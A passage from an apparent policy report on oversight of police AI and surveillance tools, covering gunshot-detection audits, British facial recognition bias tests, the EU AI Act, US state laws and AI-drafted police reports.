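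The city kept the system for three more years. Brandon Johnson, who was elected mayor in 2023 after promising to end it, let the contract expire in September 2024, although most of the city council had voted to keep the system. Aldermen who supported it argued that it brought police and ambulances to shootings that nobody had reported. Because the contract was expiring, Johnson could end the system without a new finding or a vote.

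New York's comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, audited the same product in June 2024. In eight sample months, police confirmed a shooting after 13% of alerts on average. The company met the contract's performance target, but the target took little account of alerts after which officers found nothing. The comptroller recommended that the police not renew the contract until they had studied the results more fully. The police disagreed, and in December 2024 they renewed it for three years at about $22 million.

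New York's auditor had better timing, because the contract was due to expire within six months. But the police would decide whether to renew it, and the mayor, a former police captain, supported ShotSpotter. The city's police had also rejected most of their inspector general's recommendations under the POST Act. Chicago's police also wanted to keep ShotSpotter, but their mayor overruled them.

### British tests of facial recognition

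An independent test can measure a tool's errors directly, but an auditor who reads police records cannot. The National Physical Laboratory tested the live facial recognition system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police in 2023. At a match threshold of 0.6 and with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, the software recognised 89% of the people it should have and raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at thresholds of 0.6 and above. At 0.58 and 0.56, the software raised significantly more false alerts for Black people.

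Police responded by running the cameras at a threshold of 0.6 or higher. Officers still got most of their correct alerts, and the force could cite the test in reply to critics. But the finding of no significant difference is limited evidence, because high thresholds produce so few false alerts that a test can easily miss a real gap. The later London figures, in which eight of ten people in false alerts were Black, did not settle the question either.

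The laboratory's test of the Police National Database, whose search software comes from the German company Cognitec, caused more trouble. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says that the department and police bodies commissioned the test in winter 2023, under the previous government.

The key measure was the false positive identification rate, the share of searches that return a wrong person when the right one isn't in the database. At one setting it was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. For Black women it was 9.9%. A trained operator should reject many of these wrong matches, but Asian and Black people depend on that check far more than white people do.

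A higher threshold would have removed much of the gap. Wilding and Boffey report that police leaders had known of the bias for more than a year before the public did. In September 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month.

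The fall of three quarters overstates the loss to detectives, because some of the missing candidates were strangers whom the police were better off not seeing. Without knowing how many were the right person, nobody can say how many crimes went unsolved because of the higher threshold. The police had the search records and could have followed up a sample before reversing the change, but they put the threshold back within a month.

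The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025 through links in a consultation on new facial recognition law, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The ICO had learned of the bias only the week before. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces in England and Wales, said police had deployed the tool "without adequate safeguards".

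The policing minister, Sarah Jones, replied that the government had "already taken action" on the findings (Parallel Parliament). Asked in the House of Lords what discussions ministers had held with the ICO about the bias, Lord Hanson replied that the Home Office knew of the risk and had commissioned the testing (Parallel Parliament, *Biometrics*, 2025). That is true, but the findings stayed private for so long because the Home Office also runs the database and decided when to publish the test.

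The government's remedy was a new algorithm from the French company Idemia, which the laboratory had also tested. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) says the software is intended for a new national matching service. The Home Office said the software had no statistically significant bias and that police would try it in 2026. Ministers also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use face searches. Better software will reduce the errors the laboratory measured, but it won't stop officers from searching with poor pictures.

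### Federal facial recognition and the GAO

The GAO has reviewed federal use of facial recognition repeatedly for a decade, providing a rare record of whether agencies followed its advice. In 2016 it made six recommendations about the FBI's face searches, including testing their accuracy and publishing privacy assessments on time. Three years later the FBI had fully carried out one of the six. Federal agencies overall carry out about 70% of the GAO's recommendations within four years.

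The work that the 2021 review called for consists mostly of asking employees which outside face search systems they use and recording the answers. In March 2026, two Justice Department agencies still had no way of doing this.

The 2023 review found that FBI officials had told colleagues elsewhere in the bureau that staff had to take training before using one facial recognition service. The bureau only recommended the training, and 10 of the 196 people who had used the service had completed it. A council or regulator that asked the FBI whether it trained its users would probably have been told that it did.

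The GAO cannot force the Justice Department to act, but it publishes the status of each recommendation until it closes it. The public knows that two agencies still do no tracking only because of these updates. Chicago's inspector general also follows up, but the testers in Britain and New Jersey had no further role after reporting their results.

### When findings led to change

Strong findings did not guarantee action. Audits of gunshot detection in Chicago and New York produced nearly the same figures but led to different decisions, and the worst error rates in this record, those of the British database, led to a correction that lasted a month. Action depended more on whether the findings reached someone who could stop the programme, such as the Los Angeles commissioners or Chicago's mayor. A police force that commissions its own test can also act quickly, as Hagerstown's did, but it can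 keep the result to itself.

Timing helped when somebody with authority was already willing to act. A mayor can get rid of a tool by letting its contract expire, but a tool that is free or already paid for stays in use until someone decides to stop it. PredPol cost Los Angeles no licence fee when the inspector general reviewed it, and it stayed in use for another year.

Police accepted findings most readily when they lost little by complying. London's cameras could run at a higher threshold without losing many arrests, but a higher threshold on the national database removed most of the detectives' possible matches. The federal agencies that never listed their own systems would also have lost little by complying, but they had nothing to gain from it, whereas the Metropolitan Police gained an answer to its critics.

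An auditor's usual recommendations can also help a weak programme survive. The Los Angeles inspector general asked for clearer criteria, better data and central oversight, all of which a department can promise while keeping the tool. The successor to PredPol came with a promise to "implement systems that measure results". The inspector general had no mandate to ask whether police should score people at all, and left that question to the commissioners. If an auditor were told to test a tool against a stated standard, and the contract ended if the tool failed, the police would have to show that it works. None of the programmes here had such a condition.

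## National laws and regulators

A parliament can write the condition that those audits lacked and bind every police force in the country to it. It can forbid a tool, permit it under conditions or pass no law about it. If it passes no law, police can usually use the tool. British forces use facial recognition under their general powers to prevent and detect crime, and American forces may use any tool that their state, their city and the Constitution do not prohibit. Most recent laws permit the tools under conditions. These laws are the hardest to judge, because the same statute can stop a reckless force from using a tool and reassure a cautious one that it may start.

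### What a regulator needs

Conditions on police use of AI have little effect unless somebody outside the police can check whether they are met. Access to information matters most, and a legal right to it is not enough. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office can legally demand information, but it still learned late about the bias in the national search algorithm.

Regulators need fewer staff than one might expect to check police face searches. British police ran about 253,000 of these searches in 2024, and an inspector who reviewed 20 a day would get through fewer than 2% of them in a year. But a random sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share that used a bad picture to within about five percentage points. One inspector could review that sample in a month, if the forces had kept the pictures and handed them over.

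The regulator also needs the power to stop a police force from using a technology. Britain's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner oversees a code of practice for public cameras but cannot inspect a force or order it to switch anything off.

### The EU's limits on live identification

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its police rules are a compromise that negotiators reached in December 2023 after three days of talks. A cross-party majority in the European Parliament had voted for a total ban on live identification, while national governments pushed for police exceptions, including for predictive policing, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*.

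Article 5 forbids "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, which in practice mostly means live facial recognition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, gives the three exceptions. Police may use it when strictly necessary to:

- search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
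- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- find or identify someone suspected or convicted of an offence on a list that includes murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

Police can use these exceptions to the EU AI Act's ban on live facial recognition only if their country has passed a law adopting them. They could then search a train station for a man wanted for armed robbery, for example, but not for one wanted for shoplifting. Before starting, the force must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get permission from a court or an independent authority for a specific place, time and person. It must also notify two regulators of the use. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts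 on it, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. In an emergency, police can start first and request permission within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop and delete everything.

The Metropolitan Police could not run its present programme under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which allows live identification only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". The force chooses sites because they are crime hotspots and loads watchlists of 10,000 names or more.

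But the ban applies only to law enforcement, in public, in real time. "Real time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by briefly pausing the video. The ban does not cover a force that films a crowd on Saturday and searches the recording on Monday, or a shop that scans customers for its own purposes. According to *Recital 38*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, public authorities need no authorisation under the Act to use live identification for purposes other than law enforcement. *Recital 33* also exempts identity checks on people who refuse or are unable to say who they are, which covers much of what officers do with a face-matching phone app.

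The public will find compliance hard to check. Police register their systems in a part of the EU database that outsiders cannot see. The European Commission must publish annual figures on live identification, including how many requests courts granted, but without sensitive operational details.

### Crime prediction, later searches and national security

Article 5 also bans software that assesses the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

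The ban's reach depends heavily on the word "solely". An EU force that acted only on a score like Chicago's would probably break the rule. Los Angeles's chronic offender lists would be a harder case, because officers had recommended many of the names and a force could say that a person had made the decision. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places. The same ban in Britain would leave most predictive policing unaffected, because far more forces there have used place-based forecasts than have scored individuals.

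Article 26(10) of the Act governs searches after the event. Police who use such a search to look for a particular suspect or convict must get authorisation beforehand or ask for it soon afterwards, within 48 hours at the latest, according to SpringLex's edition of the Act. Under the text on myctrl.tools, police must stop and delete the data if the authority refuses. They also may never search in an untargeted way with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, or take a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone.

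The authorisation rule exempts the most common kind of search, in which police first identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. For example, a detective would not need approval to run a search on a still from a shop camera. Most of the searches that led to the known wrongful arrests in the United States would therefore have needed no approval under EU law, though the ban on acting on the match alone would have applied. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) highlights the sharp difference between the treatment of live and later identification, under the heading "Much ado about nothing?"

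Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity", so a police counter-terrorism unit or a private contractor can qualify. A system that detectives also use to investigate burglaries still falls under the Act. But governments first decide what counts as national security, and a regulator with no right to see an exempt system can hardly check whether the exemption applies.

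### Which EU rules apply now

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed a large part of it. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the amending law came into force on 27 July, six days before the postponed rules were due to apply.

| Rule for police | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Ban on live identification, with exceptions | Applies since February 2025 |
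| Ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | Applies since February 2025 |
| Ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping | Applies since February 2025 |
| Penalties for breaking these bans | Apply since August 2025 |
| Limits on searches after the event | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Testing, logging and human oversight of high-risk police systems | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |

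The official reasons for the delay fit the technical rules better than the rules on police conduct. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one relevant standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated by its research service. A manufacturer may need a standard to know how to test its software, but a police force can ask a judge for permission, or refrain from arresting somebody on a match alone, without one. Those duties are in the same chapter as the technical ones, however, and lawmakers postponed nearly the whole chapter, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The original Act also gave public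 authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply.

The amendment left the existing bans in Article 5, including the police clauses, unchanged, although governments that had wanted wider police powers in 2023 had a chance to ask for them again. Lawmakers added only prohibitions on AI-generated sexual images made without consent and on child abuse material.

### Hungary and France

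In March 2025, six weeks after the EU's ban on live identification began to apply, Hungary's government got a law through parliament in two days. The law let police forbid assemblies such as Pride marches in the name of child protection. Attending a forbidden assembly became a petty offence, with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use facial recognition to identify people who attended.

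An offence punished with a €500 fine falls far short of the required four-year maximum sentence, so scanning the march live would have broken Article 5. But Hungarian police normally send a picture to a state forensic institute, which compares it with official photographs. If the institute does this days later, the search counts as one after the event. Article 26(10), which covers such searches, did not yet apply and, since the amendment, will not until December 2027. Had it applied, whether the search broke it would have depended partly on whether a petty offence counts as a criminal one.

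Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban, hosted by the mayor, Gergely Karácsony. Well over 100,000 people came. In July the police announced that they would not pursue participants, but prosecutors later charged the mayor. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers better than EU law did, because fining 100,000 people would have been politically and administratively difficult. A march of 300 people in a provincial town would not have had that protection.

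A 2023 French law for the Paris Olympics authorised a trial of software that analyses video for eight kinds of event, including crowd surges, abandoned bags and people entering closed areas. The law forbade facial recognition, and the EU's ban doesn't apply to the software because it detects situations without identifying anyone. The trial was due to end in March 2025. In January, an evaluation committee found that the software detected intrusions into closed areas better than abandoned bags or falls. Parliament voted to extend the trial anyway. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April because legislators had attached it to an unrelated transport bill. The government then put the extension into its legislation for the 2030 Winter Olympics, with an end date of December 2027.

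An end date should force legislators to examine the evidence before they renew a trial. French legislators had evidence of mediocre results, but only a procedural objection interrupted the trial, and the government resolved it with another bill. French law has kept one restriction, as neither version allows the software to recognise faces.

### Enforcement and the Clearview fines

About a year after the EU's bans took effect, no regulator had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It describes the power to enforce the bans as scattered among many national authorities. Each country also decides whether its regulators may fine public bodies, so a police force may face no fine for a violation that could cost a company €35 million.

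Older data protection law has done more to constrain police use of AI. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, could inspect police systems and order changes, but it investigated the Interior Ministry only after journalists reported that police had quietly used BriefCam, a video analysis program. In December 2024 it put the ministry on formal notice over the software, having found that officers had used its face recognition function in one investigation.

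Regulators have aimed their largest fines at the American company Clearview AI, for copying billions of photographs from the internet.

| Country | Fine | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | 2022 |
| France | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the order | 2022, 2023 |
| Britain | £7.5 million, still under appeal in late 2025 | 2022 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | 2024 |

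The EU fines total about €96 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of them. The company argues that European law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers there. Regulators have no local assets to seize or staff to summon. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. In Britain, a tribunal cancelled the ICO's fine in 2023 on the ground that Clearview served only foreign police, but a higher tribunal ruled two years later that the ICO did have jurisdiction.

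The Dutch regulator also rejected the argument that fighting crime gave Clearview a legitimate reason to process people's faces, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. That helps to keep European police from becoming customers. A much smaller fine in Sweden also helped. The country's data protection authority, which has power over the police, fined them about €250,000 in 2021 because officers had used Clearview without authorisation.

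A private lawsuit in the United States restricted Clearview more than these fines did. In 2022 the company settled a case the ACLU had brought under Illinois's biometric privacy law, agreeing not to sell its database to most private businesses nationwide or, until 2027, to state and local police in Illinois.

### Britain: growth first, statute later

British police had been scanning crowds with facial recognition for about a decade when the government asked the public what the law should be. Big Brother Watch (2026) replied that the technology had spread through police forces and private companies without any specific legislation. The consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. According to *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (Ward, 2026), it drew 1,261 completed online forms and 588 emails, which the Home Office did not treat as representative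 of public opinion. The Home Office also had a survey of 3,920 adults.

In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the Home Office asked under what conditions police should be able to search other government databases. Police were already searching passport and immigration photographs without telling the public, and campaigners had gone to court over it, according to Computing's *UK police use passport, immigration photos in facial recognition without public disclosure*. Most adults in Britain hold a passport, so these searches cover far more people than searches of the police photograph database.

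The British government published its plans on 4 November 2026. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), it intends to create specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies that use biometric tools, and a single independent body to replace several existing overseers. Ministers would write a binding code of practice with the new body and a separate code for businesses. Police must also have their tools independently tested for bias, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). If a force broke the rules in an extreme case, the new body could stop it using the technology only by getting an injunction from a court. Under the EU's rules, a force must seek approval from a court or a similar authority before it starts using the technology.

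The standard for live use looks undemanding. Police would have to be led by intelligence and use the cameras only when "officers believe wanted people could be present in an area". In a city the size of London, an officer could honestly believe that about nearly any busy street. The London policy that the High Court upheld already requires more than that. Unless the bill or the code adds further requirements, the new law would let the largest user of the cameras carry on as before.

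The announcement came with more cameras, following an £11 million investment to triple the number of vans. It credited the fixed cameras in Croydon with a 10.5% fall in local crime from the previous year, but that comparison has no control area, and as of April the Home Office had made no formal assessment. The announcement also reports that police used the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 had apparently done nothing wrong that day. Many people will think those stops worthwhile, but they show how broadly the term "wanted person" can be applied, since most of those stopped were not wanted.

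William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan, and his own reply to the consultation had proposed only a "light touch" blueprint. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he wrote that the plan "lacks detail in a number of key areas". He asked how officials would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a given tool works, and whether the new body would have the money and expertise to carry out audits. He also said that the deployments he had watched differed from force to force. The details should come in the Police Reform Bill, which ministers had not yet put before Parliament in mid-November.

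Other replies differed on how strictly to limit police use. The *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supported responsible use by police and asked that data protection law remain central. Liberty wanted a law modelled on the EU's, with a short list of permitted purposes and independent authorisation for the most intrusive uses. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* argued for prohibition in most cases. In June several digital rights groups jointly set out what they considered the minimum protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

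### Immigration enforcement in Britain

Policing minister Sarah Jones said on the day of the announcement that she would not expect police to use facial recognition to find her over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws after criticism*. Four weeks earlier, her department had approved live facial recognition for administrative breaches of immigration law, which, like unpaid parking fines, are not crimes.

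The Home Office widened this programme in under a year. It began in November 2025 with a trial at Holyhead, the Welsh port for ferries from Ireland. South Wales Police and Greater Manchester Police supplied the staff and equipment, according to PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025). At first the watchlist could include only people subject to a deportation order, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with PoC at ports*. A later version of the policy covered people who had returned in breach of such an order and people wanted on a warrant for an immigration crime, at specified ports. The version of 8 October 2026 added administrative enforcement. By November the department was considering using the technology at transport hubs and public events, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home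 Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026).

None of these steps required a vote in Parliament. The Home Office's legal basis is a set of powers that it considers implied in existing immigration law. It changed the scope by revising its own document, as the Metropolitan Police did with its policy.

Errors may be more common on this list than on police watchlists, because it depends on immigration records. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group for EU citizens in Britain, pointed to past mistakes in the government's digital visa system and warned that such mistakes could lead officers to stop people who are in the country lawfully, according to The Dispute Index. Accurate face-matching software would not prevent these stops, because it would correctly match people who had been put on the list by mistake.

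The Guardian and Liberty reported the immigration plans on 4 November, the day ministers promised safeguards (Harkness, 2026, *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister*). The planned framework is meant to cover public bodies as well as police, so it could limit this use. It could also give the Home Office the explicit power it now has to infer. EU law might not prevent a similar programme, because a government could argue that administrative immigration control is not law enforcement and so needs no authorisation under Article 5.

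### American states that permit searches under conditions

Congress has passed no statute on police facial recognition. Members have proposed a moratorium several times since 2020 and, separately, a warrant requirement, but neither has become law. Several states have partly filled the gap with laws that cover searches in more detail than most city ordinances do.

Maine's 2021 facial recognition law, which passed without opposition, is probably the strictest. Police may not run searches themselves, but they can ask the state's motor vehicle bureau or the FBI to run one if they have probable cause to believe that an unidentified person in an image committed a serious crime, or if they need to identify a missing or dead person. A match alone cannot justify an arrest, and officials must keep records of the searches. Because requests go through only a couple of offices, an auditor can check compliance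 fairly easily from a central log, without visiting every police station in the state.

Montana's 2023 law requires police to get a warrant for a face search in a serious criminal investigation, except in emergencies, and bans continuous facial surveillance. A judge must therefore review the request before the search, when the detective has only a picture. In the Florida and Kentucky cases where arrest warrants went wrong, judges saw a finished case and may not have known that it began with software.

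Maryland passed a more permissive law in 2024. Police there can use facial recognition to identify suspects in listed crimes without a judge's approval, but they can search only driving-licence and police photographs, not live video. A match cannot be the only basis for probable cause, and prosecutors must tell defendants that police used the technology. The disclosure rule addresses the main problem in the Florida and Ohio trial cases, where defendants had to fight for information about a search or never heard of it. It would have helped Kimberlee Williams less, because some of the Maryland detectives may not have known about the search.

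None of the three states seems to have published comparable figures from before and after its law, so it is hard to say how much any of these laws reduced searches. The laws have at least outlasted Virginia's ban.

### The federal face-scanning app

State laws do not bind federal agents. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app compares the picture with a government collection of about 200 million images. It can return the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether they face a deportation order.

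The app uses a matching service that border officers built for airports. Travellers who are US citizens can decline the airport check, and the government says it deletes their photographs within 12 hours. According to an internal Homeland Security document that 404 Media later published, people cannot refuse when agents scan them with the phone, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. Congress did not vote on the privacy terms for the airport checks or on the weaker ones for street scans.

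The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what federal agencies may do with records on citizens and permanent residents, and a 2002 law requires them to assess the privacy effects of new systems. White House instructions from April 2025 told agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects within a year or stop using it, but an agency's own chief AI officer can grant a waiver. A 2023 Homeland Security directive limited the department's use of face recognition, but the department reportedly withdrew it early in 2025. An agency can revoke its own rule without telling anyone, so such a rule is unlikely to pass the fourth test.

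Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security in January 2026 over its immigration operations, alleging that agents had used the face recognition app Mobile Fortify in the field more than 100,000 times. A state can sue only over conduct that already affects its residents, and it must persuade a court that federal law forbids the scans. Because no federal statute covers face recognition, the state must rely on the Constitution and general rules on how agencies make decisions. In Maine, however, a resident who objected to a local officer's search could cite the section of state law that forbids it.

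### Does regulation license expansion?

Campaigners who oppose these laws argue that a statute gives police the legitimacy they most lack. The British plan partly supports this argument. In its response, the Home Office says one purpose of the framework is "supporting adoption of emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies". A chief constable who has held back for fear of a lawsuit would find it easier to buy cameras once Parliament has approved them. Hungary went further and used a statute to create a new purpose for face recognition, identifying peaceful marchers.

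But British police expanded without a statute. London's deployments rose almost eightfold in 2024 under only guidance and the force's own policy, and in less than a year the Home Office went from looking for deportees at one port to looking for people with administrative breaches. The American immigration app also spread without a statute. In these cases, the lack of a law left agencies free to expand. A law might have sped up the expansion further, though it is difficult to see by how much.

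Statutes do not always last, and they are not the only limits that can. Virginia's legislature reversed itself within about a year, and the EU put off its rules on later searches six days before they were due to start. The *Carpenter* ruling has held since 2018 without a statute. The difficulty of changing the EU's ban on live identification is probably what protects it, since an amendment needs a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and most governments. A British code of practice would be much easier to loosen, so it matters a lot which limits go into the bill and which ministers leave to the code.

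A better test of such a law is whether it forbids anything police already do or firmly plan to do. The EU's ban passes, at least on paper, since no member state may copy London's programme. Maine's passes because its police can no longer buy their own search software. The British proposal, as ministers described it in November, would require a belief that wanted people might be nearby, along with independent bias testing. The Home Office says it has already done that testing for its new search algorithm and for the vans it funds. London would have to change what it does if the law set a minimum seriousness of offence or, as Liberty proposes, required independent approval before each deployment.

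## Whether the same checks would work on more capable AI

Most of the tools that councils, courts and auditors have tried to limit do one job. A plate reader records license plates, and PredPol ranked small areas of a city by predicted crime risk. Police can now buy general AI models that read a case file, suggest what is missing and draft the next document. A more capable system could do this across all of a city's databases, then open inquiries or send officers to an address based on what it found. The older checks relied on unplanned circumstances, several of which may not hold for such a system.

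### What the checks relied on

| Circumstance | A check that relied on it |
| --- | --- |
| People inside the police who could leak, testify or ignore the tool | Plainfield's officers rarely went where PredPol sent them |
| Equipment that the public could see | Residents could tell whether a plate reader was still on its pole |
| Records that outsiders could request | Search logs revealed that local police were helping immigration agents |
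| A separate product with its own contract | Councils cancelled Flock or let it expire |
| Results too weak to be worth a fight | Small departments gave up crime forecasts without a ban |
| Time to correct a mistake | Detroit agreed to new arrest rules four years after police jailed Robert Williams |

The plate-reader cancellations had almost all of these in their favour at once, which helps to explain why they spread so fast.

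Police insiders have done less to constrain police use of AI than one might expect. A Reno detective testified that she had orders not to write up a mistaken arrest, and Plainfield's officers limited the harm from bad forecasts without meaning to. Reporters, campaigners and defence lawyers discovered most of the problems, usually by requesting records. Replacing officers with software would therefore remove a check that has seldom operated in ordinary policing. That check could matter far more in an emergency, if a government ordered the police to break up a lawful protest.

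### What police are buying

In New Jersey, police in Cape May County have used AI to look for clues in the decades-old disappearance of an 11-year-old boy, and Trenton uses it to track pedestrians and cars on its cameras. Officers in several towns use it to draft incident reports, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026).

Vendors are offering broader products. SS8's *AI triage for lawful intelligence* (2026), a sponsored white paper, promotes AI for working through "massive investigative datasets". Police Magazine's *How Motorola Solutions’ New “Insights” Platform Helps Public Safety Agencies Identify Trends* (2026) reports the announcement of an analysis platform that runs on Motorola's own AI assistant. These marketing materials don't show how police use the products, and there is little public evidence that any force lets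 such software open an inquiry or dispatch officers by itself.

AI built into other police software is hard to cancel separately. Mark43 (2026), which sells the records software in which police file their reports, advertises AI "built directly into the workflows and data agencies already use". A council could drop PredPol without disrupting anything else, but if it cancelled the records system, officers would have nowhere to file reports. The council could still order the department to switch the AI off, but the limit would then depend on a software setting that nobody outside the department can see. Boston's council had the same difficulty with the face recognition feature in BriefCam.

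Officers use some AI tools that their departments have no contract for, so an audit of the department's own software would miss them. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, looked for rules on staff who use unapproved chatbots, for example to tidy up a report on a personal phone, and found none above the level of the individual agency. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data, updated in June 2026, mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage about detecting malware.

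### AI-written police reports

Axon, the largest supplier of police body cameras in the United States, sells a program called Draft One that writes police reports. It runs the audio from an officer's camera, but not the video, through a version of ChatGPT and returns a narrative with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and copies it into the report. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

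Prosecutors decide on charges from these AI-drafted police reports, which often go untested at trial because the defendant pleads guilty. If a report mentions a threatening gesture, a defence lawyer would want to know whether the officer saw it or the software inferred it from the audio. Without the software's original draft, only the officer's memory can settle this.

Axon chose not to keep the drafts. EFF (2025) quotes an Axon product manager telling a roundtable that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. EFF campaigns against the product, but its account rests on police records and Axon's own manuals and statements. The manuals described logs that show when an officer requested a draft or signed the statement, but no way to export a list of all the reports the software had helped write, so an auditor would have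 to go through officers or reports one at a time.

When EFF asked the police in Lafayette, Indiana, for a list of reports written with Draft One, Axon's AI software, they replied that they could not make one. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which used the same software, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months. Its staff could search for them because the office required a line naming Draft One at the bottom of each one. In Frederick, Colorado, Axon first told the police that there was no filter for finding these reports, but then exported the data itself because it tracked them internally.

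Prosecutors can also act as a check. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses police narratives written with AI. A prosecutor who rejects a report can change police behaviour faster than an annual audit, because the case can't proceed without the report. But the refusal works only if officers disclose that they used AI or somebody can detect it.

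Two states have passed laws on police records written with AI. Utah's came first, taking effect in May 2025. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a disclaimer on any police record written even partly by generative AI, and requires the author to certify that they have checked it. Police don't have to keep the draft. California's law, which has applied since January 2026, is stricter. According to GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025), a report must name each AI program used, and the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings went into it. The head of the state's public defenders' association supported the bill, saying police narratives too often become "the default truth", according to the California State Senate.

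Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply with California's law. After the governor signed it, EFF wrote that Axon could change the product, officers could save the drafts themselves, or police could stop using it. Nobody seems to have published a count of how departments responded, so the law clearly passes only the first of the four tests. The statutory section also contains no penalty.

More capable software, such as an AI that read a case file and proposed a suspect, would face weaker rules than software that drafts police reports. California's law would not apply to it, because that law covers only software that drafts a report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. Utah's law would probably cover the resulting document, but would leave a defence lawyer with a disclaimer and no draft to compare with the final version.

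The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have addressed hidden settings by making each agency publish which safeguards its AI products offered and whether officers could switch them off. One of those safeguards plants obvious errors in a draft to catch officers who sign without reading. The Senate passed the bill 28–0 in February, but the House returned it in March and it went no further, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). Even under the bill, a breach of its rules would not have stopped police from using the tool or the evidence it produced.

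### Searching cameras in plain language

*Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a law review article, describes the real-time crime centres in which American police combine camera feeds, plate readers, gunshot sensors and emergency calls. Video analytics, software that recognises objects and behaviour in footage, makes this much material usable. According to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, Flock's cameras alone scan about 20 billion vehicles a month, or roughly 7,700 a second, which is more than any police force could employ people to watch.

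A number plate search looks for a particular car, but a search in ordinary words, such as "white van with a ladder", returns every person or vehicle that fits the description, much as a face search returns a list of strangers who look alike. Officers can also search for clothing or a bumper sticker supporting a political cause.

Residents can still see the cameras but not what police search for. Search logs could make up for this, and in one respect they could be better than logs of license plate searches. Someone who searches for a plate can type "investigation" as the reason, whereas the purpose of a search for people carrying placards is clear from its wording, provided that the system stores the exact words and the public can get them.

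### When following someone cost $275 an hour

Police once needed several officers to follow one person, which kept them from following many. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates the cost of following a car covertly, based on an FBI agent's pay and benefits of about $131,000 a year for 2,600 hours, or $50 an hour. The job takes about five cars, one for each direction the target might turn and one to move ahead. Five agents cost $250 an hour and running the cars adds $25, for a total of $275 an hour.

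| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covert pursuit in five cars | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper, followed by two agents in one car | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the target's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

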